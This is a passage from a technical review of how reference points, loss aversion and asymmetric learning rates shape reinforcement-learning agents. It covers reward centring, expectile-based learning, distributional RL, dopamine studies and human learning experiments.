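Under all of these rules, the value the agent records for a reward depends on more than the current state and action. Suppose an action always gives a reward of 4 in a certain state. The agent records a gain of 2 if its reference is 2, and −9 if its reference is 8. If its table has one entry for that state and action, the entry becomes a blend of the two values, in proportions that depend on the agent's recent experience. The problem is therefore no longer an MDP over those states, and the convergence proof does not cover it.

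The designer can fix this by making the reference part of the state. If the reference is a running average of rewards, the next reference depends only on the current one and the next reward, so the pair (state, reference) contains everything the agent needs. This makes the table larger. With 100 states and a reference rounded to 20 levels, the agent has 2,000 combinations to learn about instead of 100. If the reference is another agent's payoff, the state has to include whatever predicts that payoff.

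An agent that can observe its reference will also plan around it, and will sometimes reject a larger reward as a result. Suppose it receives 2 at every step, its reference is 2, and it may once take 5 instead. Let the reference jump all the way to the latest reward (w = 1), with discount factor γ = 0.9 and loss-aversion coefficient λ = 2.25. Taking the 5 is a gain of 3, but on the next step the ordinary 2 is 3 below the new reference, a discounted loss of 2.25 × 3 × 0.9 ≈ 6.1. The loss outweighs the gain, so the agent declines the 5, even though taking it would increase its total reward.

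The effect is weaker when the reference point adapts more slowly. At w = 0.1 the later losses add up to about 3.2, still slightly more than the bonus, but at w = 0.05 they add up to 2.1 and the agent takes the bonus.

Without loss aversion, a moving average does nothing of the kind. Each reward pushes up later references, and the discounted cost of this is always the same fraction of the reward. What remains is

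(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − w))

of its original weight, or 53% at γ = 0.9 and w = 0.1. Since every reward shrinks by the same factor, the best policy in an unending task does not change. The refusal of free money therefore comes from combining a moving reference with a λ above 1.

Reference points can also affect how well an agent learns the best policy. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) asked why people evolved to get used to good fortune and to compare themselves with others, when both habits make them unhappy. They simulated agents whose reward depended on the task's reward, on prior expectations and on comparison with a relative standard. These agents were less happy than ordinary ones, but they learned faster and performed better in many environments. Comparison helped mainly by encouraging exploration, because an option that falls short of the standard becomes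 unattractive and the agent tries something else. Prior expectations helped most where rewards were rare or the environment kept changing.

However, the agents did poorly when nothing limited the comparisons, and when many options were about equally good. Where they did improve, they reached good behaviour sooner, since no bias can increase the maximum original reward in such environments.

### Subtracting the average reward

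Reward centring subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward, which amounts to a moving reference point with λ = 1. Centring should not change which policy is best in an unending task, but it can make a large difference to learning.

Naik and colleagues show why centring helps with a loop of three states, where one transition has a reward of 3 and the other two have 0. The average reward is 1 per step. At γ = 0.99 the true values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Only the differences between these values matter for choosing actions, and an error of 1% in one estimate is about as large as those differences. After centring, the values are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

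Naik and colleagues then tested Q-learning on a queue in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. At γ = 0.99, the learned values were around 268 without reward centring and 0.4 with it. They also created five versions of the problem by adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward, which doesn't change the best policy. Ordinary Q-learning behaved substantially differently across the five versions, while the agent with centring learned about equally well on all of them.

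The damage is worse in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network estimates the values. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) tested four standard algorithms on 15 simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of three million steps for each combination. Adding 100 to every reward worsened the final result in 59 of the 60 combinations, even after subtracting the 100 for scoring. In one running task, the algorithms lost between 55% and 96% of their advantage over random actions, and in several other tasks some of them did worse than random actions.

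Centring removed this harm completely. It also helped with unshifted rewards, with average improvements on the robot tasks ranging from 9% for one algorithm to 158% for another. The 158% comes mostly from a single swimming task, which improved by 2,273%. The same algorithm's average improvement over the other 14 tasks was about 7%.

The agent still has to estimate the average reward. A plain running average measures the rewards of the policy that collected the data, which may explore more than the policy being learned. Naik and colleagues therefore update the estimate with the prediction error. Wan and colleagues found that updating with the prediction error worked best, although the plain average did surprisingly well. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) uses the plain average.

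Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, found a problem with the method based on prediction errors. When estimates are stored in a table, the prediction error equals the actual change in the estimate divided by the learning rate. In a neural network, the two no longer match. On the video game Breakout, an undiscounted method related to centring could make the average-reward estimate diverge without limit when it used the prediction error, and the estimate was much more stable when it used the actual change. On Pong, both versions of centring were stable, but the one that used the actual change scored higher.

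None of these experiments multiplied losses, so they are evidence for subtracting a reference but not for loss aversion. A designer who wants both has to decide which comes first. If losses are multiplied before centring, the reference stays at zero and centring only makes learning easier. Centring first turns every below-average reward into a loss. In the gamble from before, an agent that always takes the risk averages 2. Against a reference of 2, the sure payment has a value of −2.25 and the gamble −5, so the agent moves to the safe action. Its average then falls to 1, and against that reference the safe action has an even larger advantage.

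### What a constant does to human learners

Adding a constant to every payoff can also change how fast people learn. In *On Learning To Become a Successful Loser* (Bereby-Meyer and Erev, 1998), 42 students had to predict, 500 times each, which of two colours would appear. One colour came up 70% of the time, so the best strategy was to always predict it. A third of the students got 4 points for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, a third got 2 or −2, and a third got 0 or −4. Starting balances offset these differences, so the same choices earned the same expected money in every group.

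The students with 4 and 0 learned the slowest, by a clear margin. There was no significant difference between the other two groups.

Bereby-Meyer and Erev compared seven models of learning, and only one predicted this pattern. It keeps a running score for each option, updates scores by adding the payoff minus a reference point, and picks each option with a probability proportional to its score. The reference point starts at 0 and moves 1% of the way towards a payoff above it or 2% towards a payoff below it. With payoffs of 4 and 0, a correct guess of the rare colour raises that colour's score, and a wrong guess lowers it very little at first. With payoffs of 2 and −2, wrong guesses lower the score, and the model soon stops choosing the rare colour. With parameters taken from earlier work, this model fitted the data better than the other models did even after they were refitted.

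Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (1999) next tested the model in *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs*, giving 28 students payoffs of 6 and 2, or −2 and −6. The model predicted a large difference between these groups, but there was no significant difference, and both learned about as slowly as the earlier group with 4 and 0. To check whether the effect appears only when zero is a possible payoff, they added 50 trials that paid zero whatever the person chose. They again found no effect, though with only nine people in each group.

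The constant therefore seems to matter only when it moves payoffs across or close to zero. For payoffs of 104 and 100, the model predicts near-random choices even after 500 trials, which Erev and colleagues considered implausible. People seem to adjust much faster when every payoff is far from zero.

Small losses can make an option more popular. In an experiment in *Are we attracted by losses?* (Yechiam, Ashby and Hochman, 2018), 202 people chose 100 times between a sure 35 points and a risky option that gave 200 or a trivial amount with equal odds. The trivial amount was +1 for some people and −1 for others. The −1 group took the risky option less often than the +1 group in the first ten choices (51% against 59%), but more often in the last ten (88% against 79%).

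A loss multiplier can explain the early reluctance but not the reversal, because replacing +1 with −1 can only lower an option's value. Yechiam and colleagues think losses make people pay closer attention to payoffs. In the choice model they fitted to earlier experiments, sensitivity to differences in value was about twice as high in tasks with losses as in tasks without them. To imitate this, a designer would have to change how sharply the agent responds to its value estimates and leave the rewards unchanged.

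## Weighting bad surprises more than good ones

Every prediction error compares an outcome with an expectation, so a designer can make an agent loss-averse without choosing a reference point. The agent takes its rewards as they come and computes the usual prediction error, but it moves its estimate further after a bad surprise than after a good one. Its own expectation serves as the reference point. Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed this kind of agent in 2002. In their version, as Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014) describe it in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, a function Φ changes the prediction error δ before the learning rate multiplies it:

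Φ(δ) = (1 − κ) × δ, if δ is positive

Φ(δ) = (1 + κ) × δ, if δ is negative

The number κ lies between −1 and 1. At 0 this is ordinary Q-learning, above 0 bad surprises count for more, and below 0 good ones do. Each weight multiplies the learning rate, so the agent has unequal learning rates for good and bad surprises. Scaling both weights together changes only the speed of learning, so the final estimates depend on their ratio, (1 + κ) / (1 − κ), which is this agent's loss-aversion coefficient λ. A κ of 1/3 gives λ = 2, and a κ of 0.385 gives the familiar 2.25.

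### Where the estimate settles

Let an agent with λ = 2 try the gamble of +10 or −6 over and over, with nothing to follow after each try. If its estimate is 2, the true mean, then a win is a good surprise of 8 and a loss is a bad surprise of 8 that counts as 16. Losses push the estimate down harder than wins push it up, so it falls. As it falls, wins become more surprising and losses less so. The drift stops at the value V where the weighted surprises cancel on average:

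E[Φ(R − V)] = 0

Here R is the reward and E stands for the average over outcomes. For the gamble this gives

½ × (10 − V) − ½ × 2 × (V + 6) = 0, so V = −2/3

When the agent values the gamble at −2/3, a win is 10.67 above its estimate and a loss is 5.33 below it. The loss counts double, so the two balance and the estimate stays around −2/3. The safe payment is always 1, so the agent learns to value it at 1 whatever λ is. The agent therefore chooses the safe payment, although the gamble pays 2 on average.

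For a general λ, the value of the gamble settles at (10 − 6λ) / (1 + λ), which drops below 1 when λ exceeds about 1.29. The agent that multiplied its negative rewards switched at a similar point, 1.33. As λ increases further, the value under multiplied rewards, 5 − 3λ, falls without limit. The value under weighted surprises approaches −6 but never goes below it, because weighting surprises cannot push a value below the worst outcome.

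Statisticians call V an expectile, the guess that minimises the average squared error when errors on one side count more than errors on the other. *Limit Theory for Online Expectile Estimation under Short and Long Range Dependence* (2026) treats the update, with a constant learning rate, as a way of minimising this error one observation at a time. The average error is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, so the estimate tends toward the same value wherever it starts.

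Economists had arrived at the same number by another route. In 1991 Faruk Gul proposed a theory of disappointment aversion, in which people judge a risky option against the value they themselves put on it. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, prove that Gul's value is an expectile and solves

average elation = (1 + β) × average disappointment

Elation is how far an outcome exceeds V, disappointment is how far it falls short, and β is λ − 1. A disappointment-averse person computes an ordinary average after multiplying the odds of every disappointing outcome by 1 + β. With λ = 2, the even gamble becomes a one-in-three chance of +10 and a two-in-three chance of −6, which again averages −2/3.

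This weighting of probabilities differs from that of prospect theory. CPT raises the weight of both rare gains and rare losses, while an agent with λ = 2 cuts the weight of a 1% chance of winning to about 0.5%. It values a 1% chance of winning $5,000 at $25, while the expected value is $50 and the CPT formulas give $186. It values a 1% risk of losing $5,000 at −$99, so it would buy insurance but refuse lottery tickets.

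### Moving the zero point

Adding 100 to both outcomes of the gamble makes them 110 and 94. With λ = 2, the estimate settles at (110 + 2 × 94) / 3 = 99.33, which is −2/3 plus 100. The constant raises the outcome and the expectation equally, so it cancels out of every prediction error once the agent has adjusted. The same holds for any function of the prediction error alone. Shifting the zero point therefore produces no framing effect in the agent.

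The table compares it with the agent that multiplies negative rewards. The comparison uses λ = 2.25 and adds a constant to both the gamble and the sure payment of 1.

| Constant added | Multiplied losses: gamble, sure | Choice | Weighted surprises: gamble, sure | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −18, −20.25 | gamble | −11.08, −9 | safe |
| 0 | −1.75, 1 | safe | −1.08, 1 | safe |
| 6 | 8, 7 | gamble | 4.92, 7 | safe |
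| 100 | 102, 101 | gamble | 98.92, 101 | safe |

Weighting bad surprises more than good ones is therefore not enough to imitate people whose choices change with how the outcomes are described.

In a world without chance, an agent that weights bad surprises more heavily meets no surprises once it has finished learning, so its estimates are the true values and it acts exactly like an unbiased agent. It accepts a reward of −5 now to get 8 on the next step, which the agent with multiplied losses turned down. It also takes the one-off reward of 5 that the agent with a fast-moving reference point declined.

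In a maze where each step gives a reward of −1, multiplying losses changed nothing, but weighting surprises can change the route. Suppose one route always takes four steps, and a shortcut takes either two or five with equal probability, and the agent learns which when it enters. Without discounting, the shortcut's average return is −3.5, compared with −4 for the four-step route. The agent that weights surprises with λ = 2.25 values the shortcut at −4.08, so it takes the four-step route.

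One kind of framing still affects the agent's choices: how time is divided into blocks. If the agent commits to one action for a block of steps and reacts only to the total, then at λ = 2.25 it starts to prefer the gamble when blocks reach seven steps, while the agent with multiplied losses does so at five.

### From one gamble to a whole task

In a longer task, the agent is still learning to estimate the value of the next state. The economist Alan Beggs studied this case in *Reference Points and Learning* (2015), partly because Niv and colleagues (2012) had found that Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule fitted human brain scans better than ordinary learning. He starts with an agent that knows the reward R for its action and is unsure only about the next state. Before the next state appears, the agent expects V(s) − R from the future. Once it sees the new state s′, it revises this to γ × V(s′).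 A gain-loss function Ψ converts the two values into a gain or a loss, and the agent multiplies the result by its learning rate and adds it to V(s).

Beggs asks three things of the gain-loss function.

- It is zero when the revised figure equals the expectation.
- It rises with the revised figure and falls as the expectation rises.
- Its slope has an upper limit in both directions, and its slope with respect to the expectation also stays above some positive number.

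The function with two weights passes easily, because its only slopes are the two weights themselves.

The estimates can rest only where gains and losses cancel on average, as with the single gamble. Beggs calls the sure amount with this property the generalised certainty equivalent, GC. It is what the agent would regard as an even exchange for the uncertain future. At rest,

V(s) = R + GC[γ × V(s′)]

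This is the Bellman equation with GC in place of the average. If gains and losses have equal weight, GC is the average and this becomes the ordinary Bellman equation. If they have different weights, GC is the expectile, and with a suitable utility function it is Gul's value.

Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin introduced equations of this form in 1989 as recursive preferences, in which today's value combines today's payoff with a certainty equivalent of tomorrow's value. Macroeconomists use them widely, though critics have found them exotic. Beggs shows that an agent that doesn't know the probabilities can develop such preferences just by reacting unevenly to good and bad surprises.

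Whether the estimates always reach the resting point depends on the gain-loss function. In 2015 Beggs proved global convergence, meaning convergence from any starting estimates with probability 1, for functions that depend only on the difference between the outcome and the expectation. For other smooth functions the result was local, meaning that estimates that start close enough to the solution reach it with a probability as near to 1 as one likes. Beggs (2021), the journal version of *Reference Points and Learning*, extends global convergence to all cases where the right-hand side of the equation is a contraction. A sufficient condition is that adding a constant to every outcome raises GC by no more than that constant. The local result remains for preferences that combine today's payoff and tomorrow's value other than by adding them.

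The proof depends on the condition about constants and does not involve λ. Discounting narrows the gap between two tables of estimates by the factor γ, as it does for an unbiased agent, and the condition stops GC from widening the gap again.

Multiplying the sum of the reward and the later value by λ kept the estimates from diverging only when λγ was below 1. This agent instead multiplies the prediction error by λ. That error is zero when the estimate is right, so the agent settles at the true value of −10 in the one-state world where the other agent's estimates diverged.

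Loss aversion can still slow learning down. The agent does not know GC and can only push its estimates by weighted surprises, in steps small enough that the steeper side does not overshoot. In the proof by Shen and colleagues, the share of the worst error that can survive one averaged update is

1 − (1 − γ) × (smallest slope / largest slope)

With γ = 0.9 and λ = 2.25, each update is guaranteed only to shrink the worst error to 0.956 of its previous size, so cutting that error to a tenth can take 51 updates, compared with 22 for an unbiased agent. These are worst cases, and actual learning may be faster.

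To handle the choice of actions, Beggs replaces the next state's value with that of its best action, as in Q-learning. The estimates converge if learning rates shrink at the usual pace and the probability of each action in each state never falls below some fixed positive minimum. If an agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one, making the random moves rare enough brings its eventual probability of choosing the best action as close to 1 as the designer likes. "Best" here means best under the agent's own lopsided standard, so the action's undistorted return can be lower than another's, as it was for the safe choice above.

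Beggs also shows that this agent looks loss-averse in the everyday sense. When gains and losses depend only on the difference from the expectation, its best action is the one with the largest average weighted gain relative to V(s). At λ = 2, V(s) is 1 for the choice between the gamble and the safe payment. Relative to that value, the gamble offers a gain of 9 or a loss of 7, for a weighted average of 4.5 − 7 = −2.5, while the safe payment offers 0.

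### What this kind of learning cannot reach

The gamble's reward was random, but Beggs's main theorems assume that chance affects the reward only through the next state. The gamble still fits this assumption if the coin toss selects a next state that pays 10 or −6. The estimates also converge when the reward itself is random, but Beggs warns that the resulting preferences are in general time-inconsistent, so the agent may reject tomorrow a plan that it prefers today.

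Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, use the step-by-step calculation itself as the objective. Each step's value is the expectile of the sum of the reward, which can be random, and the discounted next value. The best policy then needs only the current state to choose an action. Their agent applies the expectile to chance in the environment and the ordinary average to its own random choice of action. Otherwise it would treat its own exploration as a risk, and might explore too little.

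This nested value differs from the expectile of the total return. In the earlier example with blocks of steps, the gamble was attractive when the agent judged the total over seven steps, but the agent avoided it when reacting to each step. Weighting surprises at each step may therefore not control the spread of the final total.

This kind of learning can produce only some attitudes to risk. It settles at a point defined by a plain average over outcomes, so an agent can approach that point by reacting to one outcome at a time. Beggs points out that such learning cannot produce preferences with rank-dependent weights, such as those of CPT.

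Financial analysts often measure risk by conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of some worst fraction of outcomes. CVaR does not minimise the average of any loss function, so an agent cannot learn it by adjusting a single estimate to reduce average loss. Luo and Delage give each action two estimates, one for the cut-off of the worst fraction and one for the average outcome below it, and update the cut-off much faster. Finance calls some risk measures coherent, which means, among other things, that they favour diversification and shift by the same amount as any constant added to the outcomes. The expectile is the only coherent measure that needs just one estimate.

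### Why prospect theory's own curve needs a repair

Replacing the two straight lines with Tversky and Kahneman's curve, with the prediction error as the gain or loss, breaks the slope condition for both very small and very large errors. A gain of δ has the value δ^0.88, so the slope is 0.88 / δ^0.12, which grows without limit as δ approaches zero and falls towards zero as δ grows. A gain of 0.0001 counts as about 0.0003, and a gain of a million counts as about 190,000.

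If the largest slope is infinite or the smallest slope is zero, the fraction in the bound on the surviving error is zero and the whole expression is 1, so the bound no longer guarantees that an update reduces the error. The steep part of the curve also matters more here than it did when the curve applied to rewards, because the reference point is the expectation and a learning agent's surprises often shrink towards zero.

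With an exponent of 0.5, the estimate can bounce around the correct value forever. If the outcome is always the same, the learning rate stays at 0.1, and gains and losses count equally, an estimate that is 0.0025 too low receives a correction of 0.1 × √0.0025 = 0.005, which leaves it 0.0025 too high. The next correction reverses this, and the cycle repeats. With the exponent of 0.88, the same bouncing occurs at about a hundred-billionth of a point, so the flaw is mostly a gap in the proof. In either case, a shrinking learning rate makes the bounces die away.

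The usual repair near zero is tiny. Shen and colleagues suggest either a short straight line through the reference point or a slight sideways shift of the curve. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use the shift, with a small number ε:

Φ(δ) = (δ + ε)^0.88 − ε^0.88 for gains

Φ(δ) = −2.25 × [(−δ + ε)^0.88 − ε^0.88] for losses

The curve still passes through zero and keeps its shape, but its slope at the reference point is now finite. With ε = 0.01, that slope is 1.53 for gains and 3.44 for losses.

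The far ends of the curve don't need to change as long as rewards are bounded. If rewards lie between −10 and 10 and γ is 0.9, the correct estimates lie between −100 and 100, so a prediction error cannot exceed 200 in size while the estimates stay in that range. The slope at 200 is still 0.47. Shen and colleagues continue the curve as a straight line beyond such limits and prove that this leaves the solution unchanged, while Ratliff and Mazumdar directly prove convergence within a bounded region. The repaired curve has a weaker guarantee than the two straight lines. With these numbers, it can take up to 169 updates to cut the worst error to a tenth.

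The repaired curve is still insensitive to an added constant, but it does not include prospect theory's probability weighting. For a gamble with two outcomes, the original curve with λ = 2.25 gives a 1% chance of the better outcome a weight of only 0.2%. To overweight rare gains, a designer has to make the gain side convex instead of concave, so that large good surprises count more than proportionally.

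### Many asymmetries at once

A single estimate of the average reward is the same for a sure 2 and a gamble that averages 2. Distributional reinforcement learning instead keeps many estimates of the same reward, each with its own ratio between the weights on good and bad surprises. The table shows where three such estimates settle.

| Unit | Sure 2 | +10 or −6, even odds | +18 with 20% chance, otherwise −2 |
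|---|---|---|---|
| Bad surprises count 9 times as much | 2 | −4.4 | −1.5 |
| Both count equally | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Good surprises count 9 times as much | 2 | 8.4 | 11.8 |

The middle unit learns the mean, and the others show how far the outcomes spread on each side. With many units in between, the set describes the full distribution of rewards. The asymmetry is used here to measure that distribution, and an agent can keep all these units and still act on the unbiased middle one.

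Neuroscientists have looked for such a set of units in the brain, where many dopamine neurons fire more after good surprises and less after bad ones. Studies of mice found neurons that differ in their reversal point, the size of reward at which a cell's response switches from below to above its baseline. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* reports that the cells also differed in how strongly they responded to good and bad surprises, that this difference correlated with their reversal points, and that researchers could decode the distribution of rewards from the whole group. Dopamine signals in one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, had low reversal points like those of a pessimistic unit, but *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions* calls for more specific tests before linking this to distributional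 learning.

In *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in two macaques that chose between pictures with known chances of a reward. In the anterior cingulate cortex, 41 of 213 neurons carried a prediction-error signal. Some were optimistic and some pessimistic, and a cell's reversal point in half of the trials predicted its reversal point in the other half (a correlation of 0.44). Cells that responded relatively more to good surprises also had higher reversal points (a correlation of 0.41), as the theory requires. Both correlations are moderate and come from a small group of cells, and two neighbouring regions with fewer such neurons gave no consistent evidence. A mixture of optimistic and pessimistic cells does not imply that the animals were loss-averse.

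In a second experiment, the value of the pictures kept changing, so the monkeys had to keep learning. Muller and colleagues fitted four models to 94 neurons and tested each model on data not used for fitting. The best model gave each neuron two learning rates, one for good surprises and one for bad, and two response strengths. The model with a single learning rate and a single strength did worst. The balance between a neuron's two learning rates was also stable, with a correlation of 0.62 between the two halves of the data.

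## When unequal learning rates help and when they hurt

Unequal learning rates make an agent's estimates wrong but can still improve its choices. Romain Cazé and Matthijs van der Meer showed this in 2013 for a choice between two options that each pay 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise nothing.

Let α⁺ be the learning rate after a good surprise and α⁻ the learning rate after a bad one. As before, the estimate settles where the weighted surprises cancel, which for such an option is at

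V = α⁺p / (α⁺p + α⁻(1 − p))

The formula is easier to read in odds, because the bias multiplies the odds of a reward by α⁺ / α⁻. Suppose α⁺ is four times α⁻. A reward probability of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9, which the agent learns as 4 to 9, a value of 0.31. A probability of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4, which become 4 to 4, a value of 0.5. The gap between the two options grows from 0.10 to 0.19.

A wider gap helps an agent whose choices are noisy. Under the softmax rule, which many models of learning use, the agent usually takes the option with the higher estimate and sometimes takes the other one:

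chance of taking the higher-valued option = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap / temperature))

The temperature sets the amount of noise. At a temperature of 0.1, the settled estimates give the following choices.

| Chances of reward | α⁺ / α⁻ | Learned values | Gap | Takes the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 1 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.10 | 73% |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 4 | 0.31, 0.50 | 0.19 | 87% |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 1/4 | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.03 | 58% |
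| 0.8 and 0.9 | 1 | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.10 | 73% |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 4 | 0.94, 0.97 | 0.03 | 58% |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 1/4 | 0.50, 0.69 | 0.19 | 87% |

When rewards are rare, optimism moves both estimates towards the middle of the scale, where a given change in odds changes the value most. It pushes them together near 1 when rewards are common, which is where a loss-averse agent does better. With λ = 2.25, a loss-averse agent takes the better option 83% of the time when the reward probabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, but only 63% of the time when they are 0.1 and 0.2. When the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, making either learning rate four times the other narrows the gap between the estimates from 0.20 to 0.13.

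Multiplying the odds never changes which option ranks higher, so an agent that always takes the option with the higher estimate gains nothing from the bias here. An unbiased agent can get the same benefit by choosing less noisily. At a temperature of 0.05, it takes the better option 88% of the time. The bias is useful mainly to a learner that cannot reduce its own noise. A programmer can usually lower the temperature, although an agent that sees only the results of its own choices needs some noise to keep trying both options.

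### Evolved learning rates

Options that differ in spread as well as average reward are a harder test, because the bias can then change their ranking. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* (Homma and Takezawa, 2024) used simulated evolution to set the learning rates. Each agent chose 500 times between a risky option and a safer one with less variable payoffs. It learned only from the option it chose, and its estimates started at zero. Its two learning rates and noise level were genes, random in the first generation. Agents with higher average payoffs had more offspring, which inherited the genes with small mutations.

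Homma and Takezawa ran 70 such tasks separately, each with 10,000 agents, 5,000 generations and ten repetitions. The safer option had an average reward 20 higher in half of the tasks, and the risky option did in the other half. When the safer option was better, the average α⁻ rose to between 0.63 and 0.93, while α⁺ tended to stay near its starting average of 0.5. When the risky option was better, α⁻ fell below 0.25 in most tasks, and α⁺ ended up larger than α⁻ in all but three.

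Loss-averse learning rates evolved in tasks where the safer option was better, but the agents hardly needed them there. Even the first generation, with random learning rates, mostly chose the safer option in those tasks, and almost any combination of rates works unless α⁻ is close to zero. In tasks where the riskier option was better, α⁻ made a large difference, and the first generation chose the safer option between 9% and 63% of the time, depending on the task.

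Suppose an agent values the risky option at 20 and the safer one at 10, and the risky option then pays −10. With α⁻ = 0.8, the estimate of the risky option drops to −4, so the agent switches to the safer option and learns nothing more about the risky one. With α⁻ = 0.1, the estimate drops only to 17, and the agent keeps choosing the risky option. A small α⁻ therefore makes the agent less likely to abandon a good option after a run of bad luck.

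The formula for where estimates settle depends only on the ratio of the two rates, but Homma and Takezawa found that agents with the same relative difference between their rates often behaved quite differently. This makes sense at learning rates as large as 0.8, because the estimates jump with each payoff and never settle.

Homma and Takezawa gave each agent four tasks to learn in its lifetime, with the same genes for all four. They ran 100 simulations of 1,000 agents for each possible number of tasks that rewarded risk, from none to four. When at least one task rewarded risk, α⁺ evolved to be larger than α⁻ on average. In lives that mixed both kinds of task, the average α⁻ ended up between 0.13 and 0.32, which is low enough for agents to stay with a good gamble and high enough for them to leave a bad one. The agents became much better at the tasks that rewarded risk. Their performance on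 the cautious tasks changed little, though it got slightly worse in lives with three or four risky tasks.

Agents from these mixed lives then chose between pairs of options with equal averages but different spreads. Prospect theory describes people as cautious about gains and more willing to gamble over losses. Of the agents whose ancestors had lived with one, two or three risk-rewarding tasks, 45%, 52% and 55% respectively were more cautious when the averages were positive than when they were negative. The agents had no loss multiplier or curved value function, but their estimates started at zero, so at first positive payoffs were better than expected and negative payoffs were worse. Zero therefore acted much like a reference point.

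People and animals tend to repeat recent choices, which can look like a large α⁺, so Homma and Takezawa added a gene for repetition to their simulation, but α⁺ still evolved to be larger than α⁻. Agents with a single learning rate for good and bad surprises performed about as well, and 44%, 50% and 53% of them showed the same pattern of caution about gains. The prospect-theory pattern therefore does not need unequal learning rates. Homma and Takezawa suggest that their tasks may have been too simple to reveal an advantage of unequal rates, or that animals have two rates for reasons of physiology or ancestry.

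### Learning more from results that confirm a choice

If an agent also sees the reward the other option would have given, a designer can make it learn more from good surprises about the option it chose and from bad surprises about the one it rejected. This bias widens the gap between the options' learned values whether rewards are rare or common. People showed the same bias in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2017).

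Confirmation bias multiplies the agent's estimated odds of reward for the chosen option by b, the ratio of the larger learning rate to the smaller, and divides the estimated odds for the other option by b. Suppose two options give rewards with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, and the agent mostly chooses the better one. If its learning rates are 0.35 for confirming results and 0.15 for the rest, its estimates move towards 0.81 and 0.19, which more than doubles the gap between the options.

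The danger is that the agent settles on the wrong option. Once it prefers the worse one, the bias raises that option's estimate and lowers the other's. If the agent always takes the higher estimate, this false belief can sustain itself when

b > √(odds of the better option / odds of the worse option)

With reward probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, the limit on b is 1.86. Learning rates of 0.35 and 0.15 make b 2.33, so the agent can get stuck preferring the worse option. It would then estimate the worse option at 0.56 and the better one at 0.44, a gap small enough for ordinary luck to reverse soon. Learning rates of 0.45 and 0.05 make b 9 and the false estimates 0.83 and 0.17, which are much harder to escape.

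Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, measured the net result of these effects. They simulated 45 pairs of reward probabilities, 361 combinations of learning rates and runs of up to 1,024 choices. For stable tasks, they compared an agent with confirmation bias to an unbiased agent that averages all the rewards it has seen, which is the best possible method when choices contain no noise. Without noise, the unbiased agent earned about 0.2% more. With noisy choices, at softmax temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the biased agent earned 1.6%, 4.6% and 5.5% more. Confirmation bias also increased rewards when the reward probabilities reversed or drifted during the run, again only if choices were noisy.

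These gains come from using the best combination of learning rates at each noise level, and the best amount of bias varies with the task. Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that an unbiased agent with less noise could do equally well. Their simulations of agents that see only the chosen option's result confirmed Cazé and van der Meer's rule that optimism helps when rewards are rare and pessimism helps when they are common. When agents saw both options' results, the same confirmatory rates worked well whether rewards were rare or common, which is useful to a learner that doesn't know how common rewards are.

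The bias can also save time. Lefebvre and colleagues modelled each decision as a gradual build-up of evidence, which finishes sooner when the options' estimated values are further apart. Even a bias strong enough to cause more mistakes earned more reward per second, because the agent made each choice faster. In their example the better option paid more often than not, and they caution that the result may not carry over to other cases.

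Simulations of changing environments give mixed results. In *Learning environment-specific learning rates* (2024), agents with a low α⁻ earned more when reward chances were stable. When reward chances changed, higher learning rates helped, especially a higher α⁻, because a change produces many bad surprises in a row. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports simulations in which the better option periodically became the worse one. The more α⁺ exceeded α⁻, the more often the agent chose correctly, with a correlation of 0.90 when the options gave rewards 40% and 10% of the time and 0.70 when they gave rewards 80% and 20% of the time.

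The formula for settled estimates predicts the first of these results but not the second, since the gap between the estimates for 0.8 and 0.2 is widest without any bias. A likely explanation for the second is that the optimistic agent abandons a good option less often after an occasional miss. The two sets of simulations do not directly contradict each other, because one concerns the size of α⁻ and the other the difference between the rates. But they show that a designer cannot choose a bias just from knowing that the environment changes.

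### Which surprises people learn from

In many experiments, people learn more from good surprises than from bad ones, the opposite of what loss aversion suggests. Psychologists call this positivity bias, and *Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning* (2026) describes it as a common finding. An agent with these people's learning rates would have a λ below 1.

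Xia, Master and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling changes in probabilistic reinforcement learning during adolescence*, asked 297 people aged 8 to 30 to learn which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. The correct flower won a point 80% of the time, and the wrong one 20%. In the models that best explained people's choices, a failure to win had little or no effect on learning.

The bias varies widely between people. Harada (2021), in *Three heads are better than two*, fitted learning rates to students' choices between two boxes, one of which paid more often. The learning rate was on average 0.08 higher for good surprises than for bad ones, but the standard deviation was 0.35, so the estimates for a large minority showed the opposite bias. Drugs can also shift the balance. Bellini and colleagues cite 2004 research in which patients with Parkinson's disease learned mainly from bad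 outcomes without their medication and mainly from good ones while taking drugs that act on dopamine.

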